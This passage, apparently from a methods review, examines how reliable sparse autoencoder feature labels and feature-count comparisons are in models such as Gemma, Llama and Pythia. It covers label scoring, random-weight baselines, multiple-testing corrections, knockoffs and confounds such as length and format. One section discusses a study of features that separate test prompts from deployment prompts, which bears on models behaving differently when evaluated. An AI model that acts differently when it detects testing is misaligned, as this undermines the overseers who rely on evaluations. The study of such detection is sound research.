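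For one feature, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths led to a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The wider label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. But using the whole range can also obscure a pattern. For a feature that responded to food, it led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. The passages with the strongest activations led to a food label, which scored 0.89.

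Errors on weak activations matter a great deal in an on/off count, because the strongest tenth of activations supplies only a tenth of the count. If a label fits 95% of the strongest tenth and 50% of the rest, it fits

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54.5%

of all activations. The passages with the strongest activations would look convincing, but nearly half of the count would come from something else. Adding up activation strengths instead reduces this problem, since weak activations then contribute less.

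### What activates a feature and what it promotes

A label based on activating passages describes the feature's input, but it may not cover how the feature changes what the model writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based descriptions of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. They based the output-based descriptions on either the tokens that a feature's decoder direction favours or the tokens whose scores changed most when they set the feature to a high value.

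To test a description against inputs, they had Gemini write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. To test it against outputs, they steered the model with the feature and with two random features, then asked a language model to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

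For residual-stream features in Gemma 2, the usual input-based labels passed the input test about 57% of the time and the output test 49% of the time. Labels from the two output-based methods passed the output test 55–56% of the time but did worse on the input test. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1, and labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best. The input pass rate may understate the quality of labels for rare features, because a correct label still fails if none of the ten sentences activates the feature.

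The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features from the narrow Gemma Scope dictionaries:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each describes a different aspect, and together they describe the feature better | 23% |
| The output-based description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature with no clear relation between its inputs and outputs fired on mentions of notable places, organizations and events, but promoted words about self-reflection and purpose. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it gives little evidence of how often inputs and outputs disagree when a label is poor.

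Input-based labels suit counting what texts contain, but they are a poor basis for claims about what the model is doing. A feature that activates on stories about liars doesn't necessarily make the model lie. Searching input-based labels can also miss features that are easier to describe by their effects. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words about reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple description.

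### Features that do not stand for a word or subject

A language model asked to label a feature will usually produce a label, even if the feature's main role is not to represent a subject. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 through the models' weights, without any activating texts. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores, to list the tokens the feature promotes. They called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if a few tokens dominated the list.

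About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model passed all three tests. Most of these were in the early and late layers. In Llama, almost none passed in the first layers, but over half did in the last. When the researchers matched encoder rows with input tokens instead, the pattern in Llama reversed, with many matches early and almost none after the first third of the model. A search for features tied to particular words could therefore give very different results depending on the layer and on whether it matches features to inputs or outputs.

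The figure of about a quarter depends on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each one so that half of the features passed it at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The other three-quarters may still have meaning, since a feature for irony or legal reasoning might not promote ten similar words.

Some features help determine which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. When Liu and Deng removed features that the weights identified as important for attention, the attention pattern changed far more than when they removed other features of similar size. The median ratio between the two changes was at least 43 for features that affect which tokens a given token attends to, and at least 9 for those that affect how much attention a token receives. An input-based label for such a feature could correctly describe where it fires but miss this role.

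### How far to trust a published label

Researchers may keep only features with high label scores to avoid bad labels. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how stable these scores are on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the language model that wrote the label, and the label's wording. Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw of examples alone explained 59% of the variation, while the type of SAE explained less than 7%.

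Average scores stayed fairly stable, but individual features' scores did not. When the researchers drew new examples from the same corpus, lasting differences between features explained only 18% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia and 7% on Apertus. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A list of "well-labelled deception features" might therefore change if someone repeated the scoring. Averaging each feature's score over several draws should help.

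Rewording a label had little effect on its detection score but often changed its fuzzing score, even though fuzzing scores had agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. Labels generated under different conditions were also often worded very similarly, yet their scores varied. The numbers may differ for Gemma and Llama.

Public labels may also be missing or lack evidence. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) ranked features of the chat version of Gemma 3 12B by how strongly and consistently they fired on two collections of instructions. The same four features came first on both. Neuronpedia had no activation records for three of them, and one of these also had no label. The fourth was labelled "numbers after quotes", but it fired most strongly on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". Four features are too few to estimate an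 error rate, but these four mattered most to the method, and the public evidence didn't clearly support a label for any of them.

### Good scores from partly random dictionaries

Even accurate labels would not show that an SAE had found the model's underlying features. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well dictionaries score when training can't freely choose their features. They compared their ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with three restricted versions:

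- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that stay fixed throughout training.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder rows, so training can adjust the activation thresholds but not the directions to which the features respond.

They scored labels by detection. In the probing test, they picked the single feature that best separated two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how well it classified new texts. In the editing test, they transferred feature values from one word to another. For example, moving the right values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

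The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160. At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained dictionary scored 0.90 on labels, 0.72 on probing and 0.72 on editing. The restricted dictionaries reached 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73, but these three scores come from different restricted versions.

| Model and test | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
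| Gemma 2 2B, explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 2B, probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B, editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, explained variance | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B, probing | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, editing | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

No restricted dictionary matched the trained one on every measure. Across three training runs for each of several SAE types and layers, the trained dictionaries did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, random guessing would score 0.50 on probing, so much of the trained dictionary's success doesn't require learned decoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Finding one feature that separates honest from deceptive texts is therefore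 weak evidence that the model represents deception as a single unit.

The label results are less damaging than they first appear. A label score depends on when a feature fires, which a dictionary with a frozen decoder can still learn through its encoder. Freezing the encoder is a harder test, and only about 30% of the features in that dictionary had label scores above 0.7. Label scores therefore reflect whether the activation pattern was learned.

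The soft-frozen decoder can also change more than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In the stitching experiment on Gemma, features with a similarity above about 0.4 already tended to carry overlapping information. But this can't fully explain the decoder's scores. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the similarity to a perpendicular direction to 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

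### Good labels from untrained language models

An SAE might also find features that reflect the text rather than anything the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the first layer, while others had random embeddings too.

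In many settings, especially in the larger models, fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random versions. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time it appeared, so a token no longer had a consistent vector. Label scores then fell close to chance.

The control suggests why labels for a random model's features can be accurate. A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still turns the same word into related activations. Since most words are rare, an SAE can find a feature that fires on one word or a few, and "the word 'bank'" may be an accurate label for it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while features of random models remained tied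 to a few tokens. The trained models had apparently learned more abstract features, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

Counts of well-labeled features may mostly reflect vocabulary. If a "deception" feature fires almost only on "lie" and "fraud", counting those words would give nearly the same result without a language model. Repeating the count with an SAE trained on a randomized copy of the model would show how much of a difference between two sets of texts comes from the words themselves.

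### Whether the tests are too weak

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs. Trained dictionaries might be much better than the restricted ones in ways the tests can't detect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides some evidence for this by checking how reliable the tests are in *SAEBench*, the standard suite.

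Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the test's random seed. A gap between two single runs was unlikely to be noise if it was at least about 0.016 for label scores or 0.035 for single-feature probing scores. By this rough guide, the label gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, but the probing gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise if each score came from one run. The restricted dictionary's 0.01 lead on editing is also negligible, because the trained dictionary's score had a standard deviation of 0.05 across training runs.

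A repeatable test may still fail to identify the better dictionary. Chanin compared four similar types of Matryoshka SAE, with three training runs each. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the types reliably, and label scores were not among them. On artificial data with known features, probing scores generally rose with the quality of the dictionary. But in one version of the test, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although the average similarity between an SAE's features and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

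Two other tests in the suite, which remove features and measure the effect on classifiers, could give worse scores to SAEs with more training. One of them ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues used neither test. The most reliable measure was probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, which reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference for a single feature from 0.035 to 0.004. Repeating the comparison with restricted dictionaries on this larger set would show more clearly how much it helps to train the decoder.

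Restricted dictionaries may do so well because the tests are weak. That would also weaken the case for trained dictionaries, since much of the evidence that they contain meaningful features comes from the same tests. Chanin could not check label scores against known features because artificial activations have no corresponding text for a label to describe.

Someone counting a few features can check their labels directly. For a feature labelled "deception", they can sample its activations at random from the texts in the study, including weak ones, and have people judge whether each passage involves deception. If 40 out of 50 do, the true share is probably between 67% and 89%. Mixing in passages where the feature is inactive, without telling the judges which are which, would also show whether the feature picks out deception or deception is just common in those texts.

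## Comparing feature counts between sets of inputs

Researchers most often use feature counts to compare sets of texts. They usually run two sets, such as test questions and ordinary requests, through the same model and dictionary, count how often each feature fires in each set, and list the features with the largest differences. Any two sets of texts will produce such a list. To draw a conclusion from it, we need to know whether the differences would recur in new texts from the same sources, and whether they come from the property we meant to study or from something else that differs between the sets.

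### What the usual measures count

Suppose each set has 500 documents and we count a feature once for every document in which it fires. Three invented features give these results:

| Feature | Documents in set A | Documents in set B | Difference in frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | 60 | 30 | 6 points | 2.0 |
| Past tense | 300 | 270 | 6 points | 1.1 |
| Beekeeping | 3 | 0 | 0.6 points | undefined |

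The difference in firing frequency measures how many more documents activate a feature in one set than in the other. The "legal terms" and "past tense" features tie by this measure, although the legal feature fires twice as often in set A as in set B and the past-tense feature only slightly more often. Ranking by the ratio favours rare features, and a feature that never fires in set B ranks first however rarely it fires in set A.

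Some studies report how many features are exclusive to one set. This number would include "beekeeping" and leave out the other two, although three documents are very weak evidence of a difference. Small samples produce many exclusive features by chance, even when the two kinds of text don't differ. If each set has 500 documents, a feature that fires in one in 500 documents of both kinds has a 63% chance of firing at least once in a given set. The chance that it fires in set A but not in set B is 0.63 × 0.37, or 23%. Out of 1,000 such features, about 230 would be exclusive to each set.

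Jaccard similarity measures overlap. If F and G are the sets of features active on two texts or two collections, it is

J(F, G) = |F ∩ G| / |F ∪ G|,

the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one. If each text activates 100 features, a similarity of 0.58 means that they share about 73, and 0.28 means that they share about 44. Unequal sizes lower the result. A short text that activates 50 features and a long one that activates the same 50 plus 50 others have a similarity of only 0.5. Chance lowers it too, since the 1,000 rare features above would have an expected similarity of about 0.46 between two collections of the same kind. A Jaccard value is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from similar texts.

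The share of the dictionary activated by a collection of text is the number of features that fire at least once on it, divided by the total number of features in the dictionary. It measures how varied the collection is in terms of those features. The share rises with the amount of text and falls with the number of dead features, so it is only useful for comparing collections of equal size in the same dictionary.

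None of these measures accounts for activation strength. Researchers who want to include it often use Cohen's d, the difference between the two sets' mean activations divided by their pooled standard deviation.

### How many features differ by chance

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two kinds of text don't really differ. If we accept every feature with a p-value below 0.05, we accept about 5% of the features for which there is no real difference. That is about 819 features in a dictionary of 16,384, and about 6,554 in one of 131,072. The actual numbers would be somewhat lower, because dead and very rare features can't pass the test. For example, a feature that fires in only three documents, all in set A, has a p-value of about 0.25, the chance that three coin flips all come out the same.

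In the invented example, the "legal terms" feature has a p-value of about 0.0009. This would be convincing if we had tested only that feature, but among 16,384 features, chance alone would produce about 15 p-values this low.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 features, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.000003. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it misses many real differences. A feature that fires only in set A would have to fire in about 20 documents to count as significant.

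The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates some false positives and limits their expected share of the list, known as the false discovery rate. To keep this rate at 10%, we sort the p-values of all M features from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

0.1 × k / M.

We then report the first k features. If k is 200 and M is 16,384, the 200th p-value must be at most 0.0012. Chance would produce about 20 p-values that low, which is 10% of the 200 reported features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) applies this procedure separately to each task to select features from dictionaries for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

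Testing fewer features also helps. We can skip every feature that fires in fewer than, say, 20 documents in both sets combined. This doesn't bias the comparison, because the rule doesn't depend on which set the documents belong to.

### Knockoffs

Features often fire together, so one feature may differ between two sets only because it accompanies another. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with a method called Model-X knockoffs. The method generates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every feature. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real features, but the procedure that generates them never uses the labels that divide the texts into two sets. A classifier then learns to tell the sets apart from the real features and the knockoffs together. For each feature j, we compare the weight β of the real feature with the weight β̃ of its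 knockoff:

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|.

If a feature adds no information about the labels, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones arose by chance. The method selects every feature with W of at least τ, where τ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar tested features of Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The dictionary had 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. The method selected 129 of these, with τ at 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower, because 12 would have given 13/129, just above the limit of 0.1.

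Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because the method may reject a feature that carries real information about sentiment if another feature carries the same information, or if there is too little data to detect its contribution. The 10% limit is on the average share of false discoveries over repeated experiments, so the share among these 129 features could be higher.

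The guarantee also depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated their distribution as normal, although SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. This version of the method needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar tested only 512 features. Testing a full dictionary of 131,072 features would require more than 131,072 texts. Enkhbayar chose the 512 by average activation, which excludes most rare features.

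### Independent documents and fresh texts

These tests assume that the observations are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. If r is the correlation between two tokens of a document and each document has m tokens, the variance of the average is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

For 100 documents of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 51. The 100,000 tokens then contain about as much information as 2,000 independent ones, and the true standard error is about seven times the one calculated by treating tokens as independent. A difference that appears to be five standard errors is then less than one true standard error.

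Treating each document as one observation is safer. Suvorikova and colleagues do this when they compare dictionaries, averaging each quantity over a document's tokens and estimating uncertainty by resampling whole documents. To compare two sets, we can also shuffle the labels "A" and "B" among the documents, repeat the count, and record the largest difference for any feature. After 1,000 shuffles, we know how large the largest difference tends to be by chance. This test also accounts for features that fire together. If the documents come in pairs, such as two versions of the same request, we should swap labels only within pairs.

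Choosing the features that differ most between two sets of documents, then measuring them on the same documents, exaggerates the differences between the sets. Suppose every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 fires in 10% of documents of both kinds. With 500 documents per set, the standard error of each difference is 1.9 percentage points, and the largest difference will typically be about four standard errors, or nearly 8 points. In new documents, the expected difference for the same feature is zero.

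The solution is to select features on one part of the data and test them on another. Guo and colleagues chose their candidates on 7,063 prompts and measured them on 1,755 others. Splitting the data also reduces the number of tests. If we select 100 features on the first part, the Bonferroni threshold for the second part is 0.0005 instead of 0.000003. All versions of a text, and all prompts built from the same template, should stay in the same part.

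Testing a feature on two separate halves of the data guards against chance results but not against confounds, which are other differences between the sets that could explain the result. If all the test questions are multiple-choice and none of the ordinary requests are, a feature for multiple-choice formatting will pass on both halves.

### Checking the method on known differences

We can test whether a list of features describes the right difference by trying the method on texts whose difference we already know. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Goodfire's dictionary of 65,536 features for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. They compared film descriptions from different genres, and answers that one model had written in different tones. For each feature, they calculated the share of documents in each collection that activated it,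 then subtracted one share from the other. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the known difference and gave 1 point for a match, 0.5 for a related feature and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

Jiang and colleagues then compared Grok-4's replies with those of nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts. They wrote new labels for the 200 features with the largest differences and had a language model turn these into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model checked each hypothesis against the replies. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. The researchers used feature counts only to find possible differences and measured them in the replies, so the approach avoids many of the problems with labels and absorption. It can still miss differences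 that no feature captures well.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an adapted version of this method with a simpler one, in which a language model reads pairs of replies, lists the differences and groups similar ones. Kempf and colleagues used both methods to generate hypotheses from 1,000 prompts, then tested the hypotheses on 500 others. The two methods' hypotheses predicted differences in new replies about equally well, but the SAE method's were more often about particular tokens and formatting. When one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables than another, the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, while the simpler method reported more tables.

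The SAE method also missed an obvious difference in reply length when Kempf and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version of it fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Replies averaged 496 tokens for the original and 68 for the fine-tuned version, but only the simpler method detected the difference.

### Length and format

Such a large difference in length can distort counts for many features, since a longer text gives every feature more chances to fire. If tokens were independent, a feature that fires on 0.3% of them would fire at least once in 18% of replies with 68 tokens and 77% of replies with 496. Comparing only the first 60 tokens of every reply would remove this effect but discard most of the text in the longer replies.

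Another option is to compare only texts of similar length. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, correct answer and number of tokens, and made their comparisons within each group. When they pooled the groups for a task, differences between groups accounted for most of a typical feature's association with the model's output. We can also group by topic. If both sets contain legal and medical texts in different proportions, we can compare the legal texts in one set with those in the other, do the same for the medical texts, and average the two differences.

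Format can mislead in the same way. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for features that distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. Test prompts often look like benchmark questions, while real users write more casually. The prompts therefore covered every combination of format (benchmark or casual) and context (test or deployment). The researchers first ranked features by the difference in mean activation between all test and all deployment prompts. This table splits the three features that were most strongly elevated on test prompts by format and context:

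| Format | Context | Feature 547 | Feature 134 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Test | 1.6 | 34.9 | 12.3 |
| Benchmark | Deployment, formal | 1.0 | 27.7 | 1.5 |
| Benchmark | Deployment, rewritten | 2.7 | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| Casual | Test | 44.6 | 49.3 | 0.04 |
| Casual | Deployment, formal | 46.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 |
| Casual | Deployment, matched | 13.8 | 44.1 | 1.0 |

Feature 547 had the largest overall difference, with a mean of 23.1 on test prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts. But it was nearly inactive on all benchmark-style prompts and active on all casual ones. Within the casual format, it was slightly stronger on formal deployment prompts than on tests. Without the split by format, it would have looked like a feature that indicates whether the model is being tested.

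Feature 15800 responded to tests only in the benchmark format. It promotes words for "statement" in several languages, which Nayan and colleagues link to the wording of benchmark questions. Feature 134 was more strongly active on tests in both formats, so it is a better candidate for tracking the context. But it was strongly active on every kind of prompt, so counting the prompts on which it fires would probably miss this difference in strength.

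Nayan and colleagues report that most of the features with large differences reflected formatting. They call this part of their study, which used one small model, exploratory. No feature had a decoder direction close to that of a linear probe for the same distinction, and the highest cosine similarity was 0.198. The probe may therefore rely on information spread over many features.

A similar problem affects a comparison of prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, gave two Gemma 2 models maths problems, either alone or after examples solved step by step (chain-of-thought prompts). Xie then listed the five most active features at the last token in each condition. The two lists shared no features for the 2B model (a Jaccard similarity of 0) and one feature for the 9B model (1/9, or 0.11).

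The feature labels don't clearly relate to reasoning. In the 2B model, the strongest feature under chain-of-thought prompts had a label about the beginnings of texts, and another feature's label was about punctuation. In the 9B model, the strongest had a label about automotive diagnostics. Some labels are more plausible, such as one about phrases that give reasons or justifications. But the prompts also differed in length and format, and only one kind included examples. Examples that give only the final answers would be a better control, because the prompts would then differ mainly in the reasoning steps.

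A top-five list also doesn't show which features are inactive, since a feature on only one list may have ranked sixth in the other condition. Xie discarded feature 1126 of the 9B model because it was on both lists, even though its activation rose from 73 to 88 under chain-of-thought prompts.

### Words that accompany a behaviour

Even when two sets of inputs have the same format, texts that show a behaviour usually contain words typical of it. Reasoning texts often contain "therefore" and "wait", so features for these words will separate them from other texts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* why an SAE might learn features for such words rather than for the reasoning itself.

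Suppose an activation contains a signal of strength 10 for the word "wait", always in the same direction, and an equally strong signal for the reasoning, which varies from text to text and spreads over 100 perpendicular directions. The reasoning signal then has a typical strength of only 1 in each direction. An L1 penalty that reduces every strength by 3, and sets anything smaller than 3 to zero, leaves the word signal at 7 but keeps less than 0.3% of the reasoning signal's squared strength. Ma and colleagues use this deliberately simple model only to motivate their experiments.

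Researchers studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose maximum activation per text best separated reasoning texts from other texts, as measured by Cohen's d. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words or short phrases that activated it most strongly into texts without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

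For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that the feature no longer fired. No feature passed all the tests. The standard was strict, because a feature had to not respond to typical reasoning words and had to keep firing under any paraphrase that preserved the logic. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by whichever way of inserting words had the strongest effect, which makes it easier for a feature to count as word-driven. A feature that fails could still contribute to reasoning, but an ordinary comparison of reasoning texts with other texts would not have revealed how much these features depended on a few words.

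### One language in two scripts

Comparisons between languages usually mix differences in vocabulary, grammar, script and subject. Serbian lets researchers change only the script, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and software can convert one into the other. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) ran 30 groups of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, through the five sizes of Gemma 3. Karne used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of 65,536 features at three or four layers per model and compared the features active on the last token.

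Averaged over all models and layers, the feature sets for the same sentence in the two scripts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. The similarity was 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script, 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts, and 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. The unrelated pairs are needed as a control because two random sets of 100 features from a dictionary of this size would share almost none. Without that baseline, even 0.28 could look like strong evidence of shared meaning.

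Karne concludes that changing the script affects the features less than rewording the sentence does. The results by model size support this only for the larger models:

| Pair of sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, both Latin | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, both Cyrillic | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
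| Unrelated, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, changing the script made a bigger difference than rewording, and in the 1B model the two were about equal. The similarity gap between identical and unrelated sentences in different scripts grew from 0.08 to 0.44. Identical sentences became more similar, but most of the increase came from unrelated sentences becoming less similar.

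Karne counted a feature as active if its activation exceeded 0.1, and described this as the JumpReLU threshold. That can't be right for every feature, because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each. The error may have had little effect, since the 0.1 cut-off removes nothing when a feature's own threshold is higher. The mean activations that Nayan and colleagues measured in Gemma 3 1B were mostly between 1 and 50, so many features may have thresholds well above 0.1. Repeating the count with a cut-off of zero would show whether the error changed the results.

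The choice of the last token could matter more. If the sentences end with a full stop, that token is the same in both scripts, even though the earlier tokens differ. Features that respond to full stops would then raise the similarity of all pairs, including unrelated ones. Differences in the number of tokens don't seem to explain the results, since they had almost no correlation with the overlap (0.055). Karne's 14 comparisons don't pair Serbian sentences with their English translations. Such pairs would help show how much of the overlap comes from meaning and how much from the shared language.

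A study of other languages seems to contradict these results. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted texts in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the features associated with the original and converted versions usually had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3, and the overlap between the converted versions and English was close to zero. When they shuffled the words within each sentence as a control, the overlap with the original text often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese. These features therefore seem to depend more on characters and vocabulary than on word order.

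Karne compared every feature active on a sentence, while Verma and colleagues compared only those that fire mainly on one language. Suppose a Hindi sentence activates 50 features, and its version in Latin letters activates 40 of the same features and 10 others. The two versions share 40 of 60 distinct features, a similarity of 0.67. If the 40 shared features also fire on many other languages, Verma and colleagues' selection removes them, and the similarity of the remaining features is zero. Most features could therefore be independent of script even if the features that identify a language are not. Serbian may also be an easy case, because training data contains plenty of ordinary Serbian text in both scripts but less automatically converted Hindi.

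### Choosing training texts by the features they activate

A share of activated features can be useful even if we don't know exactly what each feature means, provided that we test the result independently. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, used such a share to judge training data for language models. They first had a language model pick out the SAE features relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic requests. They then calculated

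coverage = (relevant features active in the training set) / (relevant features active in a large reference set).

Coverage is more informative when measured against the relevant features that fire on a reference set than against the whole dictionary, which includes irrelevant features and features that never fire on that set. Li and colleagues counted a feature as active in a text if its maximum activation exceeded a cut-off. On the toxicity task, coverage across training sets correlated at 0.95 with how well the resulting models detected toxic requests.

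Training sets with higher coverage might produce better models only because they are larger or better in other ways. To test this, Li and colleagues generated examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the features missing from a small training set. Detection improved at each step, even when they kept the number of new examples at 200. Using more examples for the same features helped less. This is good evidence that the count can guide the choice of training texts, because the researchers measured success by the trained model's performance, not by the dictionary.

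The list of missing features depends on the cut-off. It stayed almost the same for cut-offs between 1 and 2, but a cut-off of 4 left so few features that performance suffered. Adding texts can't lower coverage, so comparisons between training sets should use sets of the same size or report their sizes.

### Comparing Gemma with Llama

If a text activates 4,000 features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B and 3,000 in one for Llama 3.1 8B, we can't conclude that Gemma represents more about the text. The developers of each dictionary largely chose its L0, and a higher L0 alone could explain the larger count. The two models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same document may have more tokens in one than in the other.

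Dividing feature counts by dictionary width doesn't make them comparable across dictionaries, because the dictionaries also differ in their training texts, their dead features and how much their features are split or absorbed. The rule for when a feature counts as active can differ too. For example, Verma and colleagues used TopK dictionaries for Llama and JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma.

We also can't match features across the two models by comparing their decoder directions, because the models' activation vectors have different lengths (3,584 and 4,096 numbers) and cosine similarity requires equal lengths. Suvorikova and colleagues compare directions only between dictionaries trained at the same place in the same model. Comparisons between different sizes of one model need similar caution. Each size of Gemma 3 has its own dictionaries, so part of the trend Karne found could come from the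 dictionaries rather than the models.

Researchers can usefully check whether a result recurs in different models. Verma and colleagues found little overlap between original and converted scripts in both Llama and Gemma, including models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to one model or type of SAE. But if the similarity were 0.20 in one model and 0.25 in the other, we could conclude almost nothing from the difference.

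We can also match features by the documents on which they fire. If a feature in each model fires on 90% of a set of legal documents and 1% of other documents, the two features detect much the same thing, even though their directions aren't comparable. With labelled documents, we can choose the best group of features for a concept in each dictionary, then measure on new documents how many cases the group finds and how often it is wrong. The result depends on both the model and its dictionary, so a lower score for Llama could mean that its dictionary is worse.

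Texts written by different models are easier to compare, because one model and one dictionary can process them all. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4 with other models by counting Llama 3.3 70B features in all the models' replies. The counts described how the replies differed as Llama processes them, and required no access to Grok-4's internal activity. Li and colleagues also used one model's features to choose texts for another. Training examples chosen with Llama's features improved Qwen2 7B by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points more than examples chosen with Qwen's own features.

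We can use one dictionary for two versions of the same model, such as a base model and its chat version, if it reconstructs the activations of both about equally well. Both versions should then receive the same texts, with the same wording and surrounding markers. Otherwise a difference in format would again look like a difference between the models.

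## Whether counted features explain what the model does

Suppose a feature fires on 60% of a model's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. With a few thousand answers, chance can't explain the gap. The feature may still be nearly useless for spotting errors, and removing it may leave every answer unchanged. Whether a feature correlates with errors, predicts them or causes them must therefore be tested separately.

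### Correlation, prediction and causation

To test for a correlation, we count how often the feature fires with and without the behaviour, taking the same precautions as in any comparison of two sets of texts. To test prediction, we fit a probe to the feature's activations on some examples and score it on others. A common score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If we only record whether the feature in the example is on or off, its score is

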